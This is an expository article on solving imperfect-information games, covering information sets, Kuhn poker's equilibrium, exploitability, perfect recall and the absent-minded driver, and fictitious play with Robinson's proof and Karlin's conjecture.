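# Information sets and approximate Nash equilibria in imperfect-information games, from poker solvers to deep learning

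## What it means to solve a game with hidden information

A game has imperfect information when a player must sometimes act without knowing everything that has happened so far. In poker, each player sees their own cards and all the betting but not the opponent's cards, whereas in chess both players see the whole position. Mathematicians have studied games like poker since the 1920s. For two players with directly opposed interests, most of the work has sought a strategy that at least breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who has studied the strategy. Solving such a game means computing such a strategy, exactly or to within a small error.

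### The game tree

Game theorists model a game as a tree. Play begins at the root and follows one branch per move until it reaches a leaf, where every player receives a payoff. At every other node, either a player chooses the next move or a chance event, such as a shuffle or deal, determines it with fixed probabilities that everyone knows. A history is the full sequence of moves so far, including chance events, so each node corresponds to one history. A game is zero-sum if the payoffs at every leaf add up to zero, as they do when two people play for each other's chips.

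Information sets represent hidden information. Each one is a group of nodes whose histories look identical to the player whose turn it is. A player holding a queen, for example, cannot tell whether the opponent has a jack or a king, so a strategy must prescribe the same behaviour throughout the set. That behaviour may be random, so a strategy gives a probability for each action at each of the player's information sets.

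Information sets can also represent simultaneous moves. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), the guide to a software library of games and algorithms, describes rock-paper-scissors as a turn-based game in which the first player writes a choice on a slip of paper and places it face down. The second player can't see which of the three choices was made, so all three histories belong to one information set and moving second gives no advantage.

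A chess program can evaluate a position without knowing how it came about, but a poker program cannot. Whether to call a bet depends on which hands the opponent would have bet, and that depends on how often the opponent expects a call. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the poker program of that name, gives this circularity as the reason a poker situation is hard to analyse in isolation.

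### Kuhn poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced poker to a game small enough to solve by hand. The deck has three cards, which Kuhn numbered 1 to 3 and later authors call jack, queen and king. Each of the two players antes one chip and draws a card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 then passes or bets one chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold and lose the ante, or call, in which case the player with the higher card wins two chips from the other. If player 1 passes, player 2 can also pass, and the higher card wins one chip. If player 2 bets instead, player 1 must fold or call.

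The betting can go five ways for each of the six deals, so the game has 30 endings. Player 1 decides at the start, and again if player 1 passes and player 2 bets. Player 2 decides after player 1's opening pass or bet. With three possible cards at each of these four decision points, there are 12 information sets, each containing two histories, one for each card the opponent might hold. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) counts 58 histories in the whole tree. Researchers still test new algorithms on this game, as in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), usually alongside Leduc poker, a six-card game with two betting rounds and 936 information sets.

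Some choices in Kuhn poker are easy. Nobody should call with the jack or fold the king. Player 1 should not open with a bet on the queen either, because the jack will fold and the king will call; passing costs no more against the king and gives the jack a chance to bluff. Kuhn's solution fills in the rest:

| | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, opening | bet with probability α | pass | bet with probability 3α |
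| Player 1, facing a bet after passing | fold | call with probability α + 1/3 | call |
| Player 2, after a pass | bet with probability 1/3 | pass | bet |
| Player 2, facing a bet | fold | call with probability 1/3 | call |

Player 1 may choose any α from 0 to 1/3, so there are infinitely many solutions for that seat. Player 2 has only one.

A bet with the jack is a bluff, since it can win only if the opponent folds. Player 2 has to bluff sometimes. If player 2 bet only with the king, player 1 would fold the queen to every bet, and player 2 would never win more than the ante with the king. But if player 1 always folds the queen, bluffing with the jack is profitable, because it turns a one-chip loss into a one-chip win when player 1 has the queen and loses only one extra chip when player 1 has the king. If player 2 bluffs with every jack, though, player 1 does better to call with every queen,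 and the bluffs lose money.

The circle closes at the frequency where the queen does equally well by calling and by folding. Let player 2 bet the jack with probability $b$ and the king always. The two cards are equally likely, so calling wins 2 with weight $b$ and loses 2 with weight 1, while folding loses 1 in both cases:

$$2b - 2 = -(b + 1), \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Player 2 faces the same calculation when holding the queen after player 1 opens with a bet, so player 1 must bet the king exactly three times as often as the jack. (If α = 0, player 1 never opens with a bet on either card.) The calling frequencies follow from the bettor's payoffs. If player 2 calls with the queen with probability $c$, player 1 earns $\tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac12(1 - 3c)$ on average by opening with a bet on the jack, against a certain $-1$ for passing. The two are equal when $c = 1/3$.

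Whether bluffing is worthwhile depends on the size of the bet relative to the ante. A successful bluff gains two antes and a failed one costs an extra bet, so bluffing gains nothing once the bet reaches twice the ante. Kuhn solved the game for other ratios and found that bluffing disappears at that point and the game is then worth zero to both players.

When the ante and bet are equal, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. This is quickest to check when α = 0. Player 1 then always loses 1 chip with the jack, loses an average of 1/3 with the queen, and wins an average of 7/6 with the king, which gives a mean of −1/18. Kuhn thought this disadvantage plausibly came from having to act first.

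### What predictability costs

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, calculated exactly how much a perfectly informed opponent wins from several stock player types in Kuhn poker. Their "nit" bets and calls with the king and otherwise passes and folds. This cautious strategy loses 0.25 chips per hand to this opponent, averaged over the two seats.

To beat the nit, an opponent in the second seat folds to any bet, because a bet can only mean a king, and bets after any pass, because the nit will fold. That wins one chip two times in three and loses one chip the third time, for an average gain of 1/3. In the first seat, the opponent bluffs with the jack, passes with the queen and folds it to a bet, for an average gain of 1/6. A "maniac" who makes the opposite error, bluffing with every jack and calling with every queen, also loses 0.25 per hand to an opponent who calls with the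 queen and never bluffs.

The equilibrium strategy in the table gains nothing from either character's predictability. Its frequencies make an opponent holding a jack indifferent between bluffing and giving up, and an opponent holding a queen indifferent between calling and folding, so an opponent who always makes the same choice in these situations loses nothing by it. An equilibrium player is safe against the nit but does not exploit the nit's play. To win the 0.25, a player has to leave equilibrium and become predictable too.

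### Best response, equilibrium and the minimax theorem

Write $\sigma_i$ for player $i$'s strategy, $\sigma_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone else, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff. A best response to $\sigma_{-i}$ is a strategy that makes $u_i$ as large as possible while the others stay as they are. The most that player $i$ could gain by switching is

$$\delta_i(\sigma) = \max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

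The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if $\delta_i(\sigma) = 0$ for every player, and an ε-equilibrium if $\delta_i(\sigma) \le \varepsilon$ for every player. The concept comes from John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), which assumes that players act independently and form no coalitions. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

In general this is weaker than it sounds. A game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and a player who follows one of them has no protection if the others follow another. Two-player zero-sum games escape the problem because of the minimax theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games"):

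$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) \;=\; \min_{\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) \;=\; v.$$

On the left, player 1 announces a strategy and player 2 picks the most damaging reply. In the middle, player 2 announces first. By the theorem, the two results are equal, so a player loses nothing by announcing a strategy first, as long as they reveal only the probabilities and not the move they draw from them. This equality depends on randomising. In rock-paper-scissors without it, whoever announces first loses, so the left expression is −1 and the middle one is +1. When each move has probability 1/3, both are 0.

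The number $v$ is the value of the game. Player 1 has a strategy that earns at least $v$ on average whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has one that holds player 1 to at most $v$ on average. These are exactly the equilibrium strategies. Any equilibrium strategy for one seat forms an equilibrium with any for the other, so it does not matter which one a program finds. In Kuhn poker, $v = -1/18$ for player 1, for every permitted α. If the players swap seats after each hand, the seat advantage cancels, and no opponent can do better than tie in expectation against an equilibrium strategy, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*.

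None of this carries over to three-player games. Nash and Lloyd Shapley analysed a small three-player poker game and found that it has no well-defined value at some ratios of ante to bet.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

For any game larger than a toy, programs only come close to equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how close. The exploitability of a single strategy for player 1 is its shortfall from the value when the opponent plays a best response:

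$$\mathrm{expl}(\sigma_1) = v - \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

The nit in the first seat loses 1/3 per hand at worst, where equilibrium play loses 1/18, so its exploitability there is 5/18.

For a pair of strategies the usual starting point is the sum $\delta_1 + \delta_2$, which Lanctot and colleagues call NashConv. In a zero-sum game the players' current payoffs cancel, which leaves

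$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\sigma) = \max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1', \sigma_2) + \max_{\sigma_2'} u_2(\sigma_1, \sigma_2').$$

*Approximate exploitability* (2020) notes that this lets us score a pair of strategies without knowing the value of the game, which is useful because finding the value is generally as hard as solving the game.

Papers define "exploitability" differently. Both Lanctot et al. and Rudolph et al. divide the sum of the $\delta_i$ by two, which gives the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays each seat half the time. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the term for the undivided sum. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, uses it for the largest single $\delta_i$, which is the smallest ε for which the strategies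 form an ε-equilibrium.

Two nits playing each other break even, but a best response to a nit would earn 1/6 in the first seat and 1/3 in the second. Their exploitability is therefore 1/2 as a sum, 1/4 as an average and 1/3 as a maximum. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which form each paper uses. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reran published experiments, reports all its results as averages for consistency.

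An exact figure requires computing a best response, and the standard method visits the entire game tree. This is trivial for a tree with 58 histories, but for the forms of poker people actually play, it ranges from a serious computing project to impossible.

### Texas hold'em and its units

Most of the large experiments use heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em. Before the deal, one player posts a forced bet called the small blind and the other posts the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player receives two private hole cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up three shared cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each stage. On their turn, players may fold, check (stay in without betting when there is no bet to match), call, bet or raise. If nobody folds, the player who can make the best five-card hand from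 their own two cards and the five shared ones wins the pot. In limit hold'em, every bet has a fixed size, and the game has just under 10^14 decision points. In no-limit hold'em, players may bet any amount up to all their remaining chips, and the game has more than 10^160 decision points.

Researchers report win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/hand or mbb/g (for "per game"), while poker players prefer big blinds per hundred hands, or bb/100; 10 mbb/hand equals 1 bb/100. Exploitability is often given in the same units, but it measures results against the worst possible opponent rather than particular ones. A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, or 750 mbb/hand on average. Margins between strong players are far smaller. The program Claudico's loss to a team of professionals in 2015, by 91 mbb/hand (9.1 bb/100),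 counted as a huge defeat.

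## Information partitions and perfect recall, 1928 to 1957

Von Neumann's 1928 paper already covered games in which players know only part of what has happened. It described a game as a fixed series of steps, each a chance draw or a player's choice, with rules for what each player knows at each step. Von Neumann then replaced each player's separate decisions with a single choice, made before the game, of a complete plan for every situation that might arise. This was enough to prove the minimax theorem, but it was less useful for computing a strategy, because even small games have a great many complete plans. Over the next thirty years, mathematicians worked out how to describe a player's knowledge at each decision, and when a player can randomise one decision at a time without losing anything.

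### Partitions of the possible plays

Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took up the problem of description in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They started from the set of all possible plays, where a play is one complete course of the game. A partition divides a set into non-overlapping cells that together cover it. For each move, one partition of the plays represents what an all-seeing umpire would know at that point. Two plays share a cell if they agree on every earlier move. A second partition represents what the player about to move knows. Each of its cells is a union of the umpire's cells, and something is hidden from the player whenever a cell contains more than one of the umpire's cells.

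In Kuhn poker, once both players have their cards, the umpire's partition has six cells of five plays, one cell for each deal. Player 1 sees only one card, so Player 1's partition has three cells of ten plays. The cell for the queen contains the five plays in which the opponent has the jack and the five in which the opponent has the king.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also noticed that a player who sees a move does not necessarily learn what the mover knew. Player 1 knows their own card when betting, but player 2 sees only the bet, which is a clue to the card and may be misleading. In bridge, such clues pass between partners. The book treats bridge as a two-player game in which each side acts through two people who cannot see each other's hands. Each player therefore knows one hand at the first turn and a different one at the next, and so forgets information during the game.

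### Kuhn's tree

Kuhn's "Extensive Games and the Problem of Information" (1953) moved the partitions from complete plays to the nodes of a tree. A game in this form includes the tree, the chance probabilities, the payoffs and, for each player $i$, a partition $\mathcal{I}_i$ of the histories at which $i$ moves. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ can share a cell only if $A(h) = A(h')$, where $A(h)$ is the set of actions available at $h$.

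The cells of $\mathcal{I}_i$ are player $i$'s information sets. All histories in a cell must offer the same actions, because otherwise the player could tell them apart by the available options. Kuhn also required that no play pass through the same cell twice. Some later authors dropped this condition and obtained strange results.

The 58 histories of Kuhn poker consist of 30 endings, 24 decisions and 4 chance moves (one for the first card and three for the second). Here QK means the deal that gives player 1 a queen and player 2 a king. Player 1 opens in one of six histories, which the partition pairs by player 1's card: JQ with JK, QJ with QK, and KJ with KQ. If player 1 passes, player 2 faces six histories, paired by player 2's card: QJ with KJ, JQ with KQ, and JK with QK. The pairs are the same after an opening bet, but they form separate cells because player 2 can tell a bet from a pass.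 If player 2 bets after a pass, player 1 faces six more histories, again paired by player 1's card. The two players' partitions group the same deals differently, so player 1 cannot tell QK from QJ, while player 2 cannot tell it from JK.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had attached each player's knowledge to a numbered move, so a player always knew how many moves had gone before. *A characterization of von Neumann games in terms of memory* calls games with this property "von Neumann" games: any two decision nodes in the same information set have the same number of predecessors. Kuhn's trees do not have to satisfy this condition. Suppose a coin toss decides whether player 1 gets a turn before player 2, and player 2 does not learn how the coin fell. Player 2's information set then contains one history with a single move and one with two. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's form can describe this game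 only by adding a dummy move in place of player 1's missing turn.

Kuhn's definition also admits games that no dummy move can repair. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015) gives an example in which a coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether she went first, and earns 1 if she is right. Each has a single information set covering both possibilities, so she should be right half the time whatever she guesses. But if the organiser asks whoever goes first at one o'clock and the other player at two, a player with a watch can tell whether she went first. No fixed timetable avoids this, because player 1's information set would have to come before player 2's if the coin falls one way and after it if the coin falls the other way.

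A fixed timetable exists exactly when merging each information set into a single point leaves a graph with no directed cycles, a condition a computer can check quickly. Random delays can hide the order of play to any desired accuracy, but Jakobsen and colleagues proved that for some games the time required grows as a tower of exponentials. In Texas hold'em, a timetable of one action per unit of time works because every action is public.

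### Pure, mixed and behaviour strategies

A pure strategy specifies one action at every information set, including those that the player's own earlier choices rule out. In Kuhn poker, a player who always opens with a bet on the king still needs an instruction for what to do with the king after passing and facing a bet. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws one complete plan before the game and follows it. A player using a behaviour strategy instead randomises separately at each information set, with probabilities specified for that set. Kuhn's solution to his poker game, with its bluffing probability α, is a behaviour strategy.

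A mixed strategy takes far more probabilities to specify than a behaviour strategy. Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets with two actions each, and therefore $2^6 = 64$ pure strategies. A mixed strategy requires 63 independent probabilities, while a behaviour strategy requires six. For a player with 100 such information sets, the numbers are about $10^{30}$ and 100.

### Perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem

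One would expect so much shorter a description to lose something. Kuhn proved that it loses nothing, provided the player never forgets.

To make "never forgets" exact, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define a player's experience at a history. It is the sequence of information sets the player has met and actions the player has taken on the way there, ending with the current information set. Write it $X_i(h)$. Player $i$ has perfect recall if

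$$X_i(h) = X_i(h') \quad \text{whenever } h \text{ and } h' \text{ lie in the same information set.}$$

In Kuhn poker, a player 1 who holds the queen, passes, and then faces a bet has had the same experience whether the opponent has the jack or the king. Suppose a new rule made player 1 forget the card before answering the bet. All six histories at that point would then form one information set, but player 1's experience before reaching it would differ depending on which of the three cards was dealt, so the game would no longer have perfect recall.

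Kuhn's theorem, as Foo and Schipper (2025) state it, is that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Two strategies are equivalent if they give the same probabilities of reaching each node of the tree whatever the other players do, so the player's expected payoff is also the same.

The proof that perfect recall is enough builds the behaviour strategy directly. Let $\mu(s)$ be the weight that the mixed strategy puts on the pure strategy $s$. For an information set $I$, let $S(I)$ be the pure strategies that take all of the player's own actions on the way to $I$. The probability of action $a$ at $I$ is then the share of those strategies, by weight, that go on to choose $a$:

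$$\sigma_i(a \mid I) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S(I),\; s(I) = a} \mu(s)}{\sum_{s \in S(I)} \mu(s)}.$$

If the denominator is zero, the mixed strategy never reaches $I$, and any probabilities can be assigned there. Game theory lecture notes from NYU set the probability of $a$ to the total weight of all pure strategies that choose $a$ at $I$.

Perfect recall ensures that $S(I)$ is the same for every history in $I$, because the player's own actions leading to each of them are the same. It also ensures that the strategies that reach $I$ and choose $a$ are exactly the ones that can reach the player's next information set along that path. When we multiply the player's probabilities along a path, each denominator therefore cancels the numerator before it. This leaves the total weight of the pure strategies that take all of the player's actions on the path, which is the probability that the mixed strategy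 assigned to those actions. The moves of chance and the opponents contribute the same factor under the mixed and behavior strategies.

Suppose player 1 mixes three plans for the queen in Kuhn poker: bet, but fold to a bet after a pass, with probability 1/2; pass and then call, with probability 1/3; and pass and then fold, with probability 1/6. The equivalent behaviour strategy passes with probability 1/2 and, facing a bet after that, calls with probability $\tfrac13 / \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$. The total weight of the plans that call, 1/3, would be too low because it is a share of all plans, including the one that bets at the start and never reaches this decision.

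Nash's theorem provides an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and for games with perfect recall, Kuhn's theorem converts it into an equilibrium in behaviour strategies, the shorter form. Sakos (2025) also makes this connection in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*.

*Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2026) extends the result to players who may not realise that some events or actions are possible. With perfect recall, every mixed strategy still has an equivalent behaviour strategy, given a further condition that rules out certain false beliefs about the past. The converse holds only if the player's awareness also stays constant along each path of play.

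### When players forget

Without perfect recall, a mixed strategy can produce distributions over outcomes that no behaviour strategy can. Suppose a player chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and chooses left or right again. A mixed strategy can go left both times with probability one half and right both times otherwise. A behaviour strategy makes each choice independently, so if it sometimes goes left twice and sometimes goes right twice, it must also sometimes go left and then right. Bridge partners have the same problem, because they can agree on a joint plan beforehand but cannot coordinate random choices they make separately during play.

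This gap can leave a game with no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies, a result that Piccione and Rubinstein credit to Kuhn and to the mathematician John Isbell. Deciding whether a game with this gap has such an equilibrium is NP-hard.

In a 1957 paper, Isbell also studied a more extreme kind of forgetting, where a path through the game tree can pass through the same information set twice. Kuhn had ruled this out. Piccione and Rubinstein call it absentmindedness, and their example of it became famous.

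### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a motorway. If he turns off at the first exit, he ends up in a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second exit leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel at the end of the road, for a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another. His two decisions therefore belong to a single information set.

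He has only two pure strategies. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. A mixed strategy draws one of the two in the bar and applies it at both exits, so it can't earn more than 1 on average. To get home he has to continue at the first exit and turn off at the second, which no single plan allows. If he randomises separately at each exit and continues with probability $p$, he can get home, and his expected payoff is

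$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

A coin toss at each exit ($p = 1/2$) earns 1.25, and the best choice, $p = 2/3$, earns 4/3. Here a behaviour strategy beats every mixed strategy, the reverse of the example in which the player forgets whether they went left or right.

Isbell showed that this requires absentmindedness. If each path meets an information set at most once, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at that set, so moving all the probability to the best action never lowers the payoff. The driver's payoff contains $p^2$ because he uses the same probability twice on one path.

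The puzzle arises when the driver comes to an exit and reconsiders. Under his plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three. Over many trips, a fraction $1/(1 + \tfrac23) = 3/5$ of his visits to an exit are therefore visits to the first. If he gives probability $\alpha$ to being at the first exit and considers continuing with probability $p$ from now on, he expects

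$$\alpha(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)\big(p + 4(1-p)\big).$$

For $\alpha = 3/5$, the best $p$ is 1/3 instead of 2/3. The driver now wants to leave the motorway more often than he planned, although his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing new, because he was certain to reach an exit. His original plan would look right to him only if he were sure this was the first exit.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning and acting do involve different considerations, but that there is no inconsistency between them. The driver at an exit controls only what he does at that moment. If he is at the first exit, what he does at the second is for his later self to decide, so he should treat it as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Turning off now earns $\tfrac35 \cdot 0 + \tfrac25 \cdot 4 = \tfrac85$. Continuing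 earns

$$\tfrac35\left(\tfrac13 \cdot 4 + \tfrac23 \cdot 1\right) + \tfrac25 \cdot 1 = \tfrac85.$$

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. *The Forgetful Passenger* makes the general point that the driver's optimal decision at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

Piccione and Rubinstein worked through the same calculation and pointed out that the reply depends on assuming that a change of mind at one exit would not be repeated at the other. If the driver instead assumes that he would reason the same way both times, the only plan he would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which earns about 1.19, less than the original plan. They found both assumptions appealing and neither universally valid, but they had no doubt that committing to the best plan in advance is the right rule. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*,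 Gilboa (1997) favored returning to something like Kuhn's restriction, arguing that a properly formulated decision problem never has two decision nodes from one path in the same information set.

These problems do not arise for a single decision-maker with perfect recall. Such a decision-maker's strategy is optimal at the start if and only if they never reach an information set where they have a reason to revise it.

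Forgetting has practical uses. To reduce the role of luck when comparing two poker programs, researchers can let them play a series of hands, wipe their memories, and have them play the same hands again with the seats reversed. Programmers also merge a poker player's information sets to make the game small enough to solve, sometimes deliberately creating imperfect recall. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues study how much a player would gain from perfect recall. The driver, for example, would earn 4 with perfect recall, three times as much as he can without it. The gain has no upper limit in general, but they relate it to features of the game, such as how many times in a row a player can enter the same information set.

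### Building information sets from observations

Kuhn's definition takes the information sets as given and leaves open how the players came to know what they know. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, start from the observations instead. In their model, a factored-observation stochastic game, the world is in some state, one or more players act, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the actions. Every player then receives an observation, which may be empty. A player's information state is simply the sequence of their own observations and actions so far:

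$$s_i = (o^0, a^0, o^1, a^1, \dots, o^t).$$

The information set for $s_i$ is the set of all histories that would have given player $i$ this sequence. In Kuhn poker, for instance, player 2 might observe a queen and then a pass, which is consistent only with the deals JQ and KQ. These sets are also defined when it is someone else's turn, whereas Kuhn's cover only the player's own turns.

These games always have perfect recall, because a player's sequence of observations only grows. Players also have a sense of time, because they can count their observations, including the empty ones. Kovařík and colleagues proved that every game of this kind can be written as a tree with perfect recall and a consistent timetable, and that every such tree comes from at least one game of this kind. Their definition excludes the guessing game with the coin and the absent-minded driver, but they argue that every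 game real people play has both properties. Many recent papers on learning algorithms use similar definitions. Rudolph and colleagues, for example, define information states this way and note that their version is equivalent to trees with perfect recall.

### Public states

"Factored" means that every observation is split into a private part, which only one player receives, and a public part, which everyone receives and knows that everyone receives. In Texas hold'em, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains, the hole cards are private observations, while the shared cards and the betting are public. The split does not change what any player knows, so it does not affect which strategies are good, but it preserves a record of what the players know in common.

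Common knowledge is hard to recover afterwards. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a friend who would gladly collect you from the airport. You know this, and your friend knows that you would be pleased, but it isn't common knowledge unless the two of you have talked about it, so without that conversation you should probably take a taxi. A card turned face up on the table is common knowledge among the players.

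A public state is the sequence of public observations so far or, equivalently, the set of histories compatible with it. Kuhn poker has four public states in which a player has to act: after the deal, after a pass, after an opening bet, and after a pass followed by a bet. Each contains six histories, one for each deal, which form three information sets per player. In hold'em, the public state just after the deal contains 1,624,350 histories, one for each way of dealing two cards to both players. They form 1,326 information sets per player, each with 1,225 possible hands for the opponent.

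Every information set lies entirely inside one public state, and all the players know which public state they are in. They can therefore ignore every history outside that state when reasoning about each other. This makes it possible to divide a large game into smaller parts, although the parts are not fully independent.

A tree with Kuhn's information sets does not contain enough information to find these divisions, because it shows what a player knows on their turn but not when they learned it. Kovařík and colleagues give two games with different public states that produce the same classical tree. They also tested the best existing method for reconstructing public states on a limit hold'em history in which both players had put in only the default bets. The method produced five public states where a poker player would expect 12, and the five did not correspond to the betting rounds. Poker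 programs had avoided the problem because their programmers wrote the dealing and betting rules directly into the code.

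## Fictitious play and linear programming, 1949 to 1997

The first methods for computing equilibria did not use the game tree. They started from von Neumann's reduction of a game to complete plans, called pure strategies. For two players, this reduction gives a table called the normal form, with one row for each of player 1's pure strategies and one column for each of player 2's. In a zero-sum game, the table is a single matrix $A$, whose entry $a_{ij}$ is player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses strategy $i$ and player 2 uses strategy $j$.

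In 1949 George Brown of the RAND Corporation proposed solving the matrix by letting two imaginary players learn from each other's past moves, a method he published in 1951 as fictitious play. At about the same time, von Neumann and George Dantzig noticed that linear programming could solve the matrix exactly. Both methods suit small matrices, but the matrix for even a small card game is very large.

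### Fictitious play

In the first round each player picks any action. In every later round, each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as a mixed strategy and plays a pure best response to it. If $x(t)$ and $y(t)$ are the two players' frequencies after $t$ rounds, they next choose

$$i_{t+1} \in \arg\max_i \,(A\,y(t))_i, \qquad j_{t+1} \in \arg\min_j \,(x(t)^{\top}A)_j.$$

The method returns the pair of averages $x(t)$ and $y(t)$. A player only has to track the total each action would have earned against all the opponent's past moves, and play the action with the highest total.

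The table follows a run of rock-paper-scissors that *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) uses as a building block. Both players open with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. The game is symmetric, so they always make the same choice and draw every round. The last column is the highest score divided by the number of rounds, which is what a best response would earn per round against the average strategy.

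| Round | Both play | Times played (R, P, S) | Scores (R, P, S) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 | 0.33 |
| 7 | scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 | 0.29 |
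| 8 | scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.22 |
| 10 | rock | 2, 3, 5 | 2, −3, 1 | 0.20 |

The runs last 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on. Play never settles, and anyone who knew the current action could win every round. But each new run makes up a smaller share of the history, so the averages converge. After 900 rounds the players have used rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times, and the exploitability of the average is 0.022. After 90,000 rounds it is 0.0022. A hundred times as much play therefore cuts exploitability by a factor of ten, so the error is proportional to $t^{-1/2}$.

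### Robinson's proof

In 1951 the mathematician Julia Robinson proved that the averages approach the set of equilibria in every zero-sum matrix game, whatever the tie-breaking rule. Her proof is by induction on the size of the matrix. Let $G(t)$ be player 1's highest score minus the lowest total that any one of player 2's actions would have given player 1. Then $G(t)/t$ is the NashConv of the averages, and Robinson had to show that it goes to zero.

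The proof divides the history into stretches of some fixed length $L$. If an action is never a best response during a stretch, nobody plays it, so the players are in effect playing a game with one row or column fewer, starting from non-zero scores. The induction hypothesis covers this smaller game, so if $L$ is large, $G$ grows by only a tiny fraction of $L$ during that stretch.

Now suppose that every action is a best response at some point in the stretch. A score changes by at most the largest payoff in each round, so no action can be far behind the best at the end. This limits $G$ to a fixed multiple of $L$, however many rounds have been played. $G$ therefore either grows very slowly or drops back below a constant, and in both cases $G(t)/t$ tends to zero.

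As Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, note, unravelling the induction for an $m \times n$ matrix gives a rate of

$$G(t)/t = O\!\left(t^{-1/(m+n-2)}\right),$$

where $O$ means "at most a constant times". To halve this bound, the players need $2^{m+n-2}$ times as many rounds. That is a factor of 16 for rock-paper-scissors and about $10^{38}$ for Kuhn poker with its 64 pure strategies per player.

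Robinson's theorem concerns the whole set of equilibria, and the averages need not settle on any one of them. In *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, Moon (2026) gives a game in which player 1 has two actions and may mix them in any proportion from 1:3 to 3:1. He proved that in games of this kind, a player who starts with no history drifts forever, however they break ties. The drift does not make the averages more exploitable, but a programmer cannot tell that a run is finished by waiting for the strategy to stop moving.

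### Karlin's conjecture

In rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play converges much faster than Robinson's bound guarantees. In 1959 the mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured that it converges at the rate $t^{-1/2}$ in every zero-sum game. There was good reason to believe this, since close relatives of fictitious play achieve that rate, and a continuous-time version, which Harris analysed in 1998, converges at the faster rate $1/t$.

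Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample in a simple family of games. Each player names one of $n$ actions, and player 1 wins a point if they match. In equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random. Since every payoff is 0 or 1, the actions' scores often tie, and they broke these ties adversarially to slow convergence.

With three actions, player 1 repeats one action while player 2 accumulates plays of the other two. Both players then go through a slower version of the two-action game using those two actions, which widens the gap. This continues until player 1 has used all three actions equally, and the pattern can begin again. The four-action case contains the three-action run in the same way. With $n$ actions, the resulting rate is $t^{-1/n}$.

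Karlin's wording permitted arbitrary tie-breaking, so this refuted his conjecture as stated. It left open whether the conjecture holds when the players follow a fixed rule for breaking ties, and for a while that looked likely. Daskalakis and Pan's simulations with random tie-breaking, on these games and on random matrices, suggested a rate of $t^{-1/2}$. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, then proved that rate for all games in which payoffs are nonzero only when the players' actions match, provided that ties are broken by a fixed ordering of the actions. This includes the matching game above, so its slow convergence came entirely from the tie-breaking.

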